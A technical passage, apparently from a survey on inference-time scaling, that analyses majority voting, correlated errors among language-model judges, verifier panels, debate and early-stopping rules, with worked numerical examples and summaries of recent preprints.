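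The evidence on temperature is mixed. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026), a preprint about another sampling method, compared a temperature of 0.7 with a temperature of 1.3 and looser limits on which tokens the models could choose. The more random setting improved the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct but lowered that of Ling-Lite-1.5. These results suggest that no single temperature is best for every model, but they don't directly show how temperature affects the limit of voting.

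Bay and Yearick propose a more direct test, which they leave to later work. It would draw at least 256 answers to each of at least 200 problems, at several temperatures and with several sets of prompts, then compare the accuracy at which voting levels off. They predict that voting will level off at a higher accuracy in settings with more varied answers. Their theorem doesn't imply this, because answers can become more varied without changing which one is most common.

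## How much do shared errors weaken a vote?

When voters tend to get the same questions wrong, adding more of them helps less than Condorcet's theorem predicts, and accuracy may level off well below 100% even with a huge panel. Language models do tend to get the same questions wrong. In one test, the votes of nine models varied about as much as two independent votes would have, and the panel was barely more accurate than its best member.

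In most of the last two sections, all the votes came from one model. Here the voters are different models answering the same question, or different judges checking the same answer.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose n models each answer every question in a benchmark once, and each is correct on a share p of the questions. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Across the benchmark, each model's score has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between two models' scores, averaged over all pairs of models. If r is 1, all the models are right and wrong on the same questions.

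The share of correct votes on a question is the average of the n scores. Its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Each variance is p(1 − p), and the covariances average rp(1 − p), so

variance of the share = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With m independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The effective number of votes is the m that makes the two equal:

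effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/r. At r = 0.1, 10 voters count as 5.3 independent ones, 100 as 9.2 and 1,000 as 9.9. No panel counts as more than 10. *Odds Law* derives the formula for panels of problem-solvers in general. Survey statisticians have long used it for interviews with people from the same neighbourhood, whose answers resemble each other.

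### From vote shares to accuracy

A vote on a yes/no question is correct if more than half of the votes are, and the variance alone doesn't determine how often that happens. To work it out, imagine that the panel is a random sample from a large pool of similar models. On a given question, some share of the pool answers correctly. Call this share the pool accuracy. Each panel member is right with that probability, independently of the other members, so the pool accuracy plays the same role as p did for repeated samples from one model. Leaving aside questions where the pool accuracy is exactly 1/2,

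limiting error of the majority = probability that the pool accuracy is below 1/2.

*Odds Law* proves this for any common cause of the voters' errors, such as similar training data or a misleading clue in the question. A common cause limits accuracy only if it sometimes makes the voters more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose the pool accuracy is 0.2 on 10% of questions and 0.8 on the rest. A single voter is right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A huge panel gets the 90% right and the 10% wrong, so its accuracy is 90%.

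The covariance between two voters is the variance of the pool accuracy, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.0324. Dividing by 0.74 × 0.26 gives r = 0.168, so the panel never counts as more than 1/r, or about six, independent votes. Six independent voters with p = 0.74 would be right 89% of the time, which happens to be close to this panel's limit of 90%. But other panels with the same p and r, and therefore the same effective number of votes at every size, have very different limits.

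| Voters | Independent, p = 0.74 | Pool accuracy 0.8 on 90% of questions, 0.2 on 10% | 0.92 on half, 0.56 on half | 0.86 on 69%, 0.47 on 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 89% | 85% | 80% | 81% |
| 11 | 96% | 89% | 83% | 82% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 90% | 94% | 78% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% | 100% | 69% |

In the 0.92/0.56 panel, the pool accuracy never falls below 1/2, so the vote still approaches 100% accuracy as the panel grows, but correlation means this takes far more than 101 voters. In the 0.86/0.47 panel, on 31% of the questions, a slight majority of voters is wrong, and a very large panel ends up less accurate than a single voter.

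Knowing p and r does put a floor under the limit. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with variance V falls at least d below its mean with probability at most V/(V + d²). For a huge panel, V is rp(1 − p) and d is p − 1/2. In the example the bound is 0.0324/(0.0324 + 0.0576) = 36%, so the limit can be anywhere from 64% to 100%. Requiring the bound to be lower than a single voter's error, 1 − p, gives

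r < ((p − 1/2)/p)².

Under this condition, a very large panel is certain to be more accurate than one voter. At p = 0.74, the condition holds when r is below about 0.105.

In 1992, the political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes, provided that their average correlation is low enough. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later pointed out a dilemma in applying the theorem. Votes are independent only after we account for everything the voters share, including any misleading evidence in the case. But once we do that, we can't assume that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, because misleading evidence will fool most of them.

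Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore make a weaker assumption, which amounts to Liu's condition from the previous section. For any given distance from 1/2, the voters' accuracy must be that far above 1/2 at least as often as it is that far below. Larger groups are then more reliable, but their accuracy doesn't approach 100% if the voters do worse than chance on some problems. The 0.8/0.2 panel in the table meets this condition, but the 0.86/0.47 panel doesn't, because it has questions with an accuracy of 0.47 and none with 0.53.

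### How strongly do models' errors correlate?

In the preprint *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

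The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five models' votes were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best member. When Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

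On two other sets of questions about what a text implies, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate than its best member. The panel also did worse than its best member on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses. It scored 92.7% against the best judge's 95.5%, and its nine models counted as 1.99 votes.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody could have picked that judge without knowing the correct answers. The human labels may also make the correlation look stronger than it is, because on an ambiguous pair the nine models might share a defensible reading that most labellers rejected. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 votes.

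Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This fits Althoubi's finding, described earlier, that reasoning makes one model's wrong answers more alike.

According to Kohli's summary, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models also give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, and called this an "artificial hivemind".

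More recent models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 preprint by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a vote among all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote of 15 models was more accurate than 11 of them and almost ten points more accurate than the average model. They conclude that voting doesn't help, but that is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. Shared errors did lower the vote's accuracy considerably, since 15 independent voters of average accuracy would have scored about 98%.

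At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion the paper draws from it, that the models collectively know the answers and voting fails to extract them.

Li and Hai (2026) collected many more votes for *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, also a preprint. They asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items: factual claims with evidence, solutions to school mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged each item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

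Li and Hai model the correlation by giving each voter a normally distributed hidden score. A voter is right if the score is below a cutoff z, which is set so that this happens with probability p. All voters share part of the score, √ρ × W, where W is a standard normal variable and ρ is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. The rest differs from voter to voter. In a huge panel, the individual parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong when the shared part exceeds z. As the panel grows, the error rate therefore approaches the probability that W is greater than z/√ρ.

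For open models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. If each voter is right 80% of the time, z is 0.84, and a very large panel with that correlation would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. ρ differs from r, so for voters who are right half the time, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to an r of 0.39, which is close to the correlation Kohli measured.

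In this model, any positive correlation leaves some error no matter how many votes are added, because a normal variable occasionally takes extreme values. The remaining error can be tiny, and at ρ = 0.1 it would be 0.4%. This result depends on assuming a normal distribution. The 0.92/0.56 panel in the table has a positive correlation, yet its error approaches zero as votes are added.

### When everyone agrees

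Sasahara and colleagues note that unanimity is less reassuring when voters' errors are correlated. Five voters from the 0.8/0.2 panel are all wrong together on 3.3% of questions, about 28 times as often as five independent voters who are each right 74% of the time. When the panel's five voters are unanimous, they are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the independent voters.

A unanimous answer does not become more reliable when more voters agree on it. All n voters are right with probability 0.8^n on the 90% of questions where they are usually right, and they are unanimously wrong with the same probability on the other 10%. About one unanimous answer in ten is therefore wrong, whether there are five voters or fifty.

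The results from Kohli's nine judges were close to this. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs of sentences, and the label was wrong for 29 of those pairs, or 9.1%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous labels.

Someone without the correct answers can also detect shared errors by checking whether voters agree more often than independent voters would. The five voters above are unanimous on 33% of questions, while independent voters would be unanimous on 22%. But voters may also agree often because many questions are easy or because some voters are much more accurate than others. Sasahara and colleagues would adjust for both and count only the remaining agreement as evidence of shared errors.

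### Votes among verifiers

A system can also hold a vote on whether to accept a candidate answer. It calls a verifier k times, or asks k judges, and accepts the answer if most of them do. Let T be the probability that this majority accepts a correct answer and F the probability that it accepts a wrong one, with k as a subscript, so that T₁ and F₁ are the t and f of a single call. As an earlier section showed, success with many samples approaches the verifier's precision, and the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of T to F. Taking k calls instead of one therefore lowers this ceiling exactly when

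Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar, who proves this, describes it as a version of Condorcet's theorem with correlated votes.

Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. With many judge calls, a majority vote almost always accepts a wrong answer if each call has more than a 1/2 chance of accepting it. As calls are added, F therefore approaches the share of wrong answers above that threshold. It falls towards 0 if every wrong answer is below the threshold. This is the same common-cause limit as before, with the candidate answer as the common cause.

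In one of Iyengar's examples, a call has a 0.75 probability of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers and a 0.05 probability of accepting each of the other 40%, so F₁ is 0.47. Voting over many calls raises F to 0.6. Suppose 40% of the candidates are correct and every call accepts the same 90% of them, so T stays at 0.9. Voting then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. If each call instead accepts each correct answer with probability 0.6, voting raises T from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel accepts more wrong answers than a single call.

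Iyengar tested this on the Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers described earlier, which eight language-model judges had assessed. Each call went to one of the eight judges at random.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | Lower on 61% of questions | Higher on 86% of questions |
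| Average ceiling over questions | About 72% either way | From 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, 4 samples | No gain | +1.2 points |
| Change in success, 64 samples | No gain | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a single call accepted 51% of wrong answers, and many of these were accepted by most of the judges, so more calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. The extra calls changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points across all numbers of samples tested. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes were scattered enough for voting to remove some of them. A forecast that used the judges' average acceptance rates for every question predicted a gain of 10 points on GPQA with 64 samples, about twice the real gain. The forecast was too high because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

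If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, it makes sense for a panel of judges to require more approvals than a simple majority. Li and Hai defined the loss as the false rejection rate plus κ times the false acceptance rate, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. They chose the number of approvals required for each panel using half of the items and calculated the loss on the other half.

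Majority rule had an average loss of 60.3 (losses here are multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold as if the judges' errors were independent reduced the loss to 52.5, and using the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8. So about four fifths of the improvement came from considering how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is. Using the correlations produced the rest, although it changed the best threshold in 41% of cases. The researchers had planted errors in about half of the mathematics solutions and 44% of the programs, and models' own mistakes may mislead judges in other ways.

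Li and Hai show that unanimous approval may be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote if judges share more errors on bad items than on good ones. When one judge wrongly approves a bad item, the others then tend to approve it too, whereas a good item usually gets an objection or two.

### Voters that talk to each other

Some systems let models criticise each other's answers before they vote. This can correct mistakes, but it also creates another way for the models to settle on the same wrong answer.

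A simple model shows how much copying a vote can tolerate. Each voter forms an independent opinion that is right with probability p, then with probability c drops it and adopts the opinion of a leader, who is also right with probability p. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − c)p. If this is above 1/2, a huge panel overrules the leader's mistake. If it is below 1/2, the panel repeats it. The tipping point is

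c = 1 − 1/(2p),

a result due to the statistician Philip Boland. At p = 0.8 it is 37.5%. With less copying than that, the accuracy of a growing panel still approaches 100%. With more, it approaches 80%, the accuracy of the leader alone.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different vendors answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. Each model had a different role, such as an auditor who resists conformity. The models first answered independently, then went through two rounds of debate in which they read each other's answers and could change their own. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5%). The vote was correct on 74.3% of all questions. Siding with the dissenter in only those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%.

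The paper attributes the suppressed answers to correlated errors, but the 25.5% doesn't show that. Take three independent voters who are each right with probability p on a yes/no question. Two are right and one wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and one is right and two wrong with probability 3p(1 − p)². The dissenter is therefore right in a share 1 − p of the splits. Independent voters who are right 74.5% of the time would produce exactly 25.5%. They would also split on 57% of questions, compared with 39% in the experiment. The rarity of splits is a better sign of correlation, though the debate itself may have brought the models into agreement. (Most benchmarks offer more than two answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

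The majority was right more often than the dissenter, so overturning the vote helps only if there is a way to identify the cases where the dissenter is right. He and colleagues first asked another language model to read the debates and decide, but this gave worse results than keeping the majority's answer. They then trained a small classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as how often the models changed their minds and whether the dissenter had introduced new arguments. When the classifier overturned the vote and one side was right, it was correct 81% of the time. They tuned it separately for each benchmark to get the largest gain, so it may do worse on new questions.

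It isn't clear that debate adds much beyond the final vote. Choi and colleagues, as cited by He and colleagues, found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when the final answers were combined in the same way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models from 2024 in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Debate followed by a vote averaged 56.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for a vote among samples from one model. This compared two whole systems, so the three-point difference can't be attributed to the discussion alone.

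Yang and colleagues propose replacing the vote after a debate with a comparison of the arguments. Their program breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches wherever the models disagree. At each branch, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on either side, then picks the better continuation. This method was about 3.2 points more accurate than majority voting on average, across four ways of organising the models and four benchmarks. Asking a model to judge the complete answers did about as well as voting.

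On questions where the majority was wrong but some model was right, the method found the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. Majority voting gets all of these questions wrong by definition. The 3.2-point gain is the fairer figure because it also includes cases where the method overturned a correct majority.

### Weighting votes and choosing different models

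Equal weights waste information when voters differ in accuracy and when some voters copy each other. If two voters on a panel of three always give the same answer, they decide every vote and the third has no influence. Ideal weights would count those two as one voter.

Kohli tried three kinds of weights and concluded that weighting can't overcome correlated errors. One kind gave each judge a weight equal to its accuracy, and on the original 1,000 pairs it raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. But these weights had little chance of raising the score much, because the judges were nearly equal, with accuracies from 64% to 72%. The four best judges together weighed less than the other five, so the weights could only break ties. Even the logarithmic weights that are best for independent voters would almost never have changed the outcome.

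The second method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges, without using the correct answers. It scored below the plain vote on the same pairs, at 70.7%, but above it on another set, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%. The method assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, so it can rate judges who share an error as accurate. The third method calculates weights from the measured correlations. It closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another dataset.

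The effective number of judges describes only their equally weighted average, so Kohli overstates what it implies when he argues that no weighting can extract a third vote from judges whose effective number is 2.2. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2% on one of Kohli's own datasets, and from 84.3% to 90.5% on the Colombian law questions. But there is usually no way to find out which judge is best on the questions at hand, because that takes a set of questions with known answers.

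Removing a voter can also make a panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel by 1.3 points. Six of the nine possible removals improved accuracy.

Using models from different companies has done little to make their errors more independent. In Kohli's test, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number to 1.93. Li and Hai found no clear family effect on bad items after adjusting for the models' ability and the task. On Colombian law, models of similar ability chose the same options more often than models from the same company did. Some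 of this agreement is unavoidable, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

People's mistakes seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, the comparison favours people, because the correct label was defined as the one most of them chose.

If the average correlation between the nine judges fell from 0.39 to 0.20, they would count as 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. The gain in accuracy would depend on which questions the judges stopped getting wrong together. A judge that fails on different questions from the rest changes the result only when the others are almost evenly divided. On each of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong, at least four judges would have had to switch to the correct label for it to win.

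## How should one choose between voting and verifying, and pick n?

The best way to choose is to run a pilot on questions with known answers. This involves drawing several answers to each question, working out how often each method would have been right with the same amount of compute, and picking the method that is accurate enough with the least compute. Voting suits questions on which the model's most common answer is usually correct, and it rarely needs more than a few dozen samples. A verifier is worth the extra compute if it accepts correct answers much more often than wrong ones on the questions where voting fails. In one comparison, planning from a pilot came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

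### Running a pilot

The pilot questions should resemble those the system will receive in use. For each question, the developer draws m samples and records each one's final answer, whether it is correct, the verifier's verdict or score, and the cost.

The simplest way to use this log is to resample from it. To predict how often a vote among nine answers would be right, a program picks nine of the m answers at random, takes the vote, checks the result and repeats this many times. The same method works for a verifier, and it needs no formula if n is at most m. For a larger n, the developer has to estimate how p, t and f vary between questions and put those estimates into the formulas from earlier sections.

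The share of correct samples varies more between questions than p does, because chance adds to the variation. If p has variance V across questions and each question gets m samples, the observed shares have variance V plus the average of p(1 − p)/m. Subtracting that average from the observed variance gives an estimate of V. Bay and Yearick recommend a standard version of this correction. In the example below, V is 0.080, but the observed variance would be about 0.122 with four samples per question and 0.088 with twenty.

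If the log has only a few samples per question, the most common answer among them may not be the one the model gives most often. The share of questions whose leading logged answer is correct therefore estimates the accuracy of a vote among m samples, where m is the number logged per question. It may differ from the accuracy that voting approaches as more samples are drawn.

Estimates of t and f for a single question can be very rough. If a question has 20 samples and only four are wrong, the estimate of f can only be 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Pooling many questions gives a steadier estimate but hides whether the verifier makes more mistakes on hard questions.

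The developer also has to choose between sampling more questions and drawing more samples per question. To estimate a model's average accuracy, Bay and Yearick recommend drawing only about two samples per question and using the rest on more questions. Predicting the result of a vote takes more samples per question, because two answers reveal little about which answer is most common.

### A worked example

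Suppose a pilot finds three kinds of question. (Real results would be less tidy.)

| Kind of question | Share | p | Wrong answers | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.8 | All the same | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Scattered | 20% | 0.3 | All different | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Misleading | 30% | 0.2 | All the same | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A single answer is correct 52% of the time. The most common answer is correct on the easy and scattered questions, so voting's accuracy approaches 70% as n grows. If checking an answer takes twice as much compute as writing it, voting over three answers takes as much compute as writing and checking one.

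| Budget (cost of one answer = 1) | Vote | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% with 3 votes | 41.6% with 1 checked answer |
| 9 | 66.0% with 9 votes | 64.5% with 3 checked answers |
| 18 | 69.7% with 18 votes | 70.6% with 6 checked answers |
| 30 | 70.0% with 30 votes | 72.1% with 10 checked answers |
| No limit | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Voting is the best choice with a budget of 3, where the verifier does worse than a single unchecked answer, but the verifier is slightly ahead with a budget of 30. Going from 18 votes to 30 adds only 0.3 points, so a developer who chose voting would have little reason to go past 18.

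The table counts returning nothing as a failure. If the system instead returned one of the rejected answers at random, the verifier would score 66.2% with a budget of 9, about the same as the vote. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the comparison should also include that harm.

A pilot of 100 questions is too small to measure these gaps reliably. Even if the developer knew p, t and f exactly for every pilot question, the random choice of questions would give the difference between the two methods a standard error of about 2 points. The pilot would need about 400 questions for the 2.1-point lead at a budget of 30 to be twice its standard error. With a smaller pilot, it makes sense to treat the methods as equal and choose the simpler one.

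### Does planning from a pilot work?

Iyengar tested this in the October 2026 preprint, using published samples and verdicts from 26 models and 175 software agents on seven benchmarks. The options differed in which models wrote the answers, how many answers they wrote, and how much or how strictly the system checked them. For each decision, half of the questions served as the pilot, usually with 32 samples each. Iyengar's planner predicted the success of every option within the budget and chose the one with the highest predicted success. Iyengar then used the other half of the questions to measure regret, which is how far the chosen option fell short of the best one in hindsight.

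| Method | Smallest regret (points) | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Iyengar's planner, best version for each setting | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Always use the strongest model | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Divide the budget among all models | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | 3.4 | 20.7 |
| Always make one judge call per answer | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Always make nine judge calls per answer | 1.7 | 3.8 |

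The largest figures make some fixed rules look worse than they would be in practice. "Always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, largely because small budgets didn't cover even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the rule returned nothing, a failure any developer would notice. The MATH results also used a simulated verifier. On CodeContests with real tests, the planner beat this rule by only 0.3 points, which isn't statistically significant. When every model cost the same per token, the rule beat the planner by half a point.

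The planner's own range also makes it look slightly better than it is, because Iyengar tried several versions and the table uses the best one in each setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that ignored the link between the verifier's errors and the difficulty of the issue had a regret of 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 for one that modelled it. A version that chose between the two automatically had a regret of 0.6 points.

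The planner can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because any error that all the options share cancels out. An option's error is its predicted success minus its true success, and the regret is the true success of the best option minus that of the chosen one. If the planner chooses A when B is actually best, A's predicted success must be at least as high as B's, so the regret is at most A's error minus B's error. On MATH, the largest error among the options averaged 11 points, but the regret averaged only 0.5 points.

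The method had mixed results when forecasting the success rate itself. With a simulated verifier, its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a fitted power law, which kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. With real tests on CodeContests, its advantage over the power law was only 0.6 points. The fitted curve was more accurate for coverage and top-score selection, as noted earlier.

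How strictly to verify depends on n, as the software-agent data show. In the case described earlier, filtering a single patch per issue cut success from 32.5% to 25.1% because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and the system had no second attempt to use instead. The planner therefore used no verifier with one patch, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

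### More answers or more checking?

A language model can check an answer by reasoning about it step by step, and the average of several such checks gives a more reliable score. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this kind of top-score selection with voting at equal computation. If a model writes S answers and checks each one V times, and a check takes λ times as much text as an answer, the cost is proportional to

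S(1 + λV).

With λ = 2, an answer with 32 checks takes as much computation as 65 unchecked answers. The verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many answers, but it needed eight times as much computation once the checks were included.

| Model and benchmark | Computation needed to match the vote | Computation needed for the reported gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 8 × | 128 × | 3.8% |
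| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 64 × | 512 × | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 4 × | 64 × | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 × | 16 × | 2.5% |

Verification outperformed voting at large budgets because voting had stopped improving. For the first model in the table, voting accuracy levelled off at around 128 answers, so more computation could help only if it was used for something other than votes. Verification helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the first model's score, using 256 times the computation.

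Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing budget between answers and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best number of answers grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per answer as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer would draw about 3.7 times as many answers and check each one about 2.5 times as often. Iyengar's adaptation of this rule was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost 1.2 points on GPQA, where extra judge calls are more useful.

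These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results apply to verifiers that write long arguments. A test suite or a small reward model takes much less computation to run, which favours verification. Training the verifier also helps, and one that Singhi and colleagues trained for the task needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

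The comparisons so far assume that the system draws a fixed number of answers. If it instead stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, a limit of ten checked answers in the worked example still gives 72.1% success, but the system draws only 2.0 answers on average and uses 6.0 units of budget instead of 30. The verifier then succeeds more often than nine votes and uses less of the budget, so a developer who can draw answers one at a time should choose the verifier even with a budget of 9.

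Stopping early saves less computation when the model rarely solves the questions. In Iyengar's simulation of CodeContests, based on measured success and acceptance rates, it reduced computation by 5% at the smallest budget and 25% at the largest, with almost no change in the success rate. Most of the problems were too hard for any of the models, and the tests rarely accepted wrong programs, so the system usually kept drawing answers until it reached the limit. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems, and choosing the model again before each attempt, raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points.

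A system that picks the highest-scoring answer can stop sampling when another answer is unlikely to raise the best score by enough to justify the extra computation, even though the verifier never accepts an answer outright. *BEACON* (2025) proves that a rule of this kind is optimal if scores follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread the system estimates as it samples. For example, if the distribution is already known and another answer is worth generating only for an expected gain of at least 0.02 standard deviations in score, the system should stop once its best answer is about 1.7 standard deviations above average. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) develops rules that don't assume a known distribution and measures answers against the 99th percentile of scores. Both methods aim for a high score, so neither helps if the verifier gives its highest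 scores to wrong answers.

### Stopping a vote early

A vote can stop early without changing the result once the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of votes left. *EMS* (2026) uses this rule for panels of models. At least half of the votes are always needed, so the rule can't save more than about 50% of them. On the easy and misleading questions in the worked example, a nine-answer vote is decided after 6.2 votes on average.

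Larger savings require accepting some risk. One simple rule stops as soon as an answer is m votes ahead of every other answer. On a yes/no question, the odds that the leader is correct are (p/(1 − p))^m, by the formula for divided votes given earlier. Let A be the resulting accuracy. The correct answer's average lead when voting stops is mA − m(1 − A) = m(2A − 1), and each vote adds 2p − 1 to it on average, so

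average number of votes = m(2A − 1)/(2p − 1).

When each sampled answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stopping once one answer leads by three votes gives 92.7% accuracy with 6.4 votes on average, whereas a vote with a fixed number of samples needs 11 to reach 92.2%.

Another widely used rule comes from *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023). As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes it, the rule uses only the vote counts of the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂, and starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely. The leader's true share of their combined votes then has a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. Voting stops when the probability that this share exceeds 1/2 passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, voting can stop at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2.

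The 95% isn't a guarantee for each question. If two answers are equally likely, the first four votes still agree 12.5% of the time, and the rule stops. Checking after every vote also gives the rule repeated chances to stop on the wrong answer. *BARS* has a version with error bounds that allow for repeated checks, but they are too strict for the small budgets in its language-model experiments, so those experiments used a looser rule without a proven guarantee.

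With Qwen2.5-7B, the looser rule used 22.3% fewer samples on GSM8K than a fixed eight-sample vote. It also declined to answer 18.8% of the questions, so this isn't a saving at equal performance. On MATH, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it refused half of the difficult questions. This may be a good trade when an extra refusal does less harm than an extra mistake, as when a person can take over.

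All of these rules estimate whether the leading answer is the model's most common one, but the most common answer may be wrong. On the misleading questions in the worked example, 80% of samples give the same wrong answer, so a vote stops as quickly on them as on the easy ones. A developer should therefore measure the accuracy of early-stopped votes in the pilot rather than rely on the stopping threshold.

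*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two kinds of early stopping. On Countdown arithmetic puzzles, returning the first answer that the verifier scored above a threshold, with about two draws on average, was more accurate than voting with the lead rule at any budget. But the budget counted only the answers drawn, not the compute used to run the verifier.

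Skipping the vote saves more computation than stopping it early. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that stopping after two votes instead of five cuts the computation for a question by a factor of 2.5 at most, while skipping the vote saves all the computation it would have used.

### Combining votes and scores

A weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for each answer instead of counting every vote equally. Suppose the correct answer makes up a share u of the samples and its main rival a share v. With many samples, the correct answer beats the rival if

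u × (average weight of the correct answer) > v × (average weight of the rival).

If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the average weights are t and f, so the condition is t/f > v/u. On the misleading questions in the worked example, v/u is 4 and t/f is only 2, so a vote among accepted answers still fails. Returning a random accepted answer does better, succeeding up to 33% of the time. If f fell from 0.4 to 0.15, t/f would rise to 5.3. The vote among accepted answers would then approach 100% accuracy, while a random accepted answer would be correct only 57% of the time. Combining voting with verification therefore helps when the verifier is accurate enough to offset how much more often the model produces the wrong answer than the correct one.

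Di and colleagues prove that a weighted vote can fail even if every score is exactly right. Their proof allows partial credit for partly correct answers. For example, suppose the best answer scores 1 and makes up 15% of samples, while a partly correct answer scores 0.5 and makes up 40%. Their weighted totals are 0.15 and 0.20, so the partly correct answer wins. Selecting the top-scoring answer would return the best one as long as it appeared among the samples.

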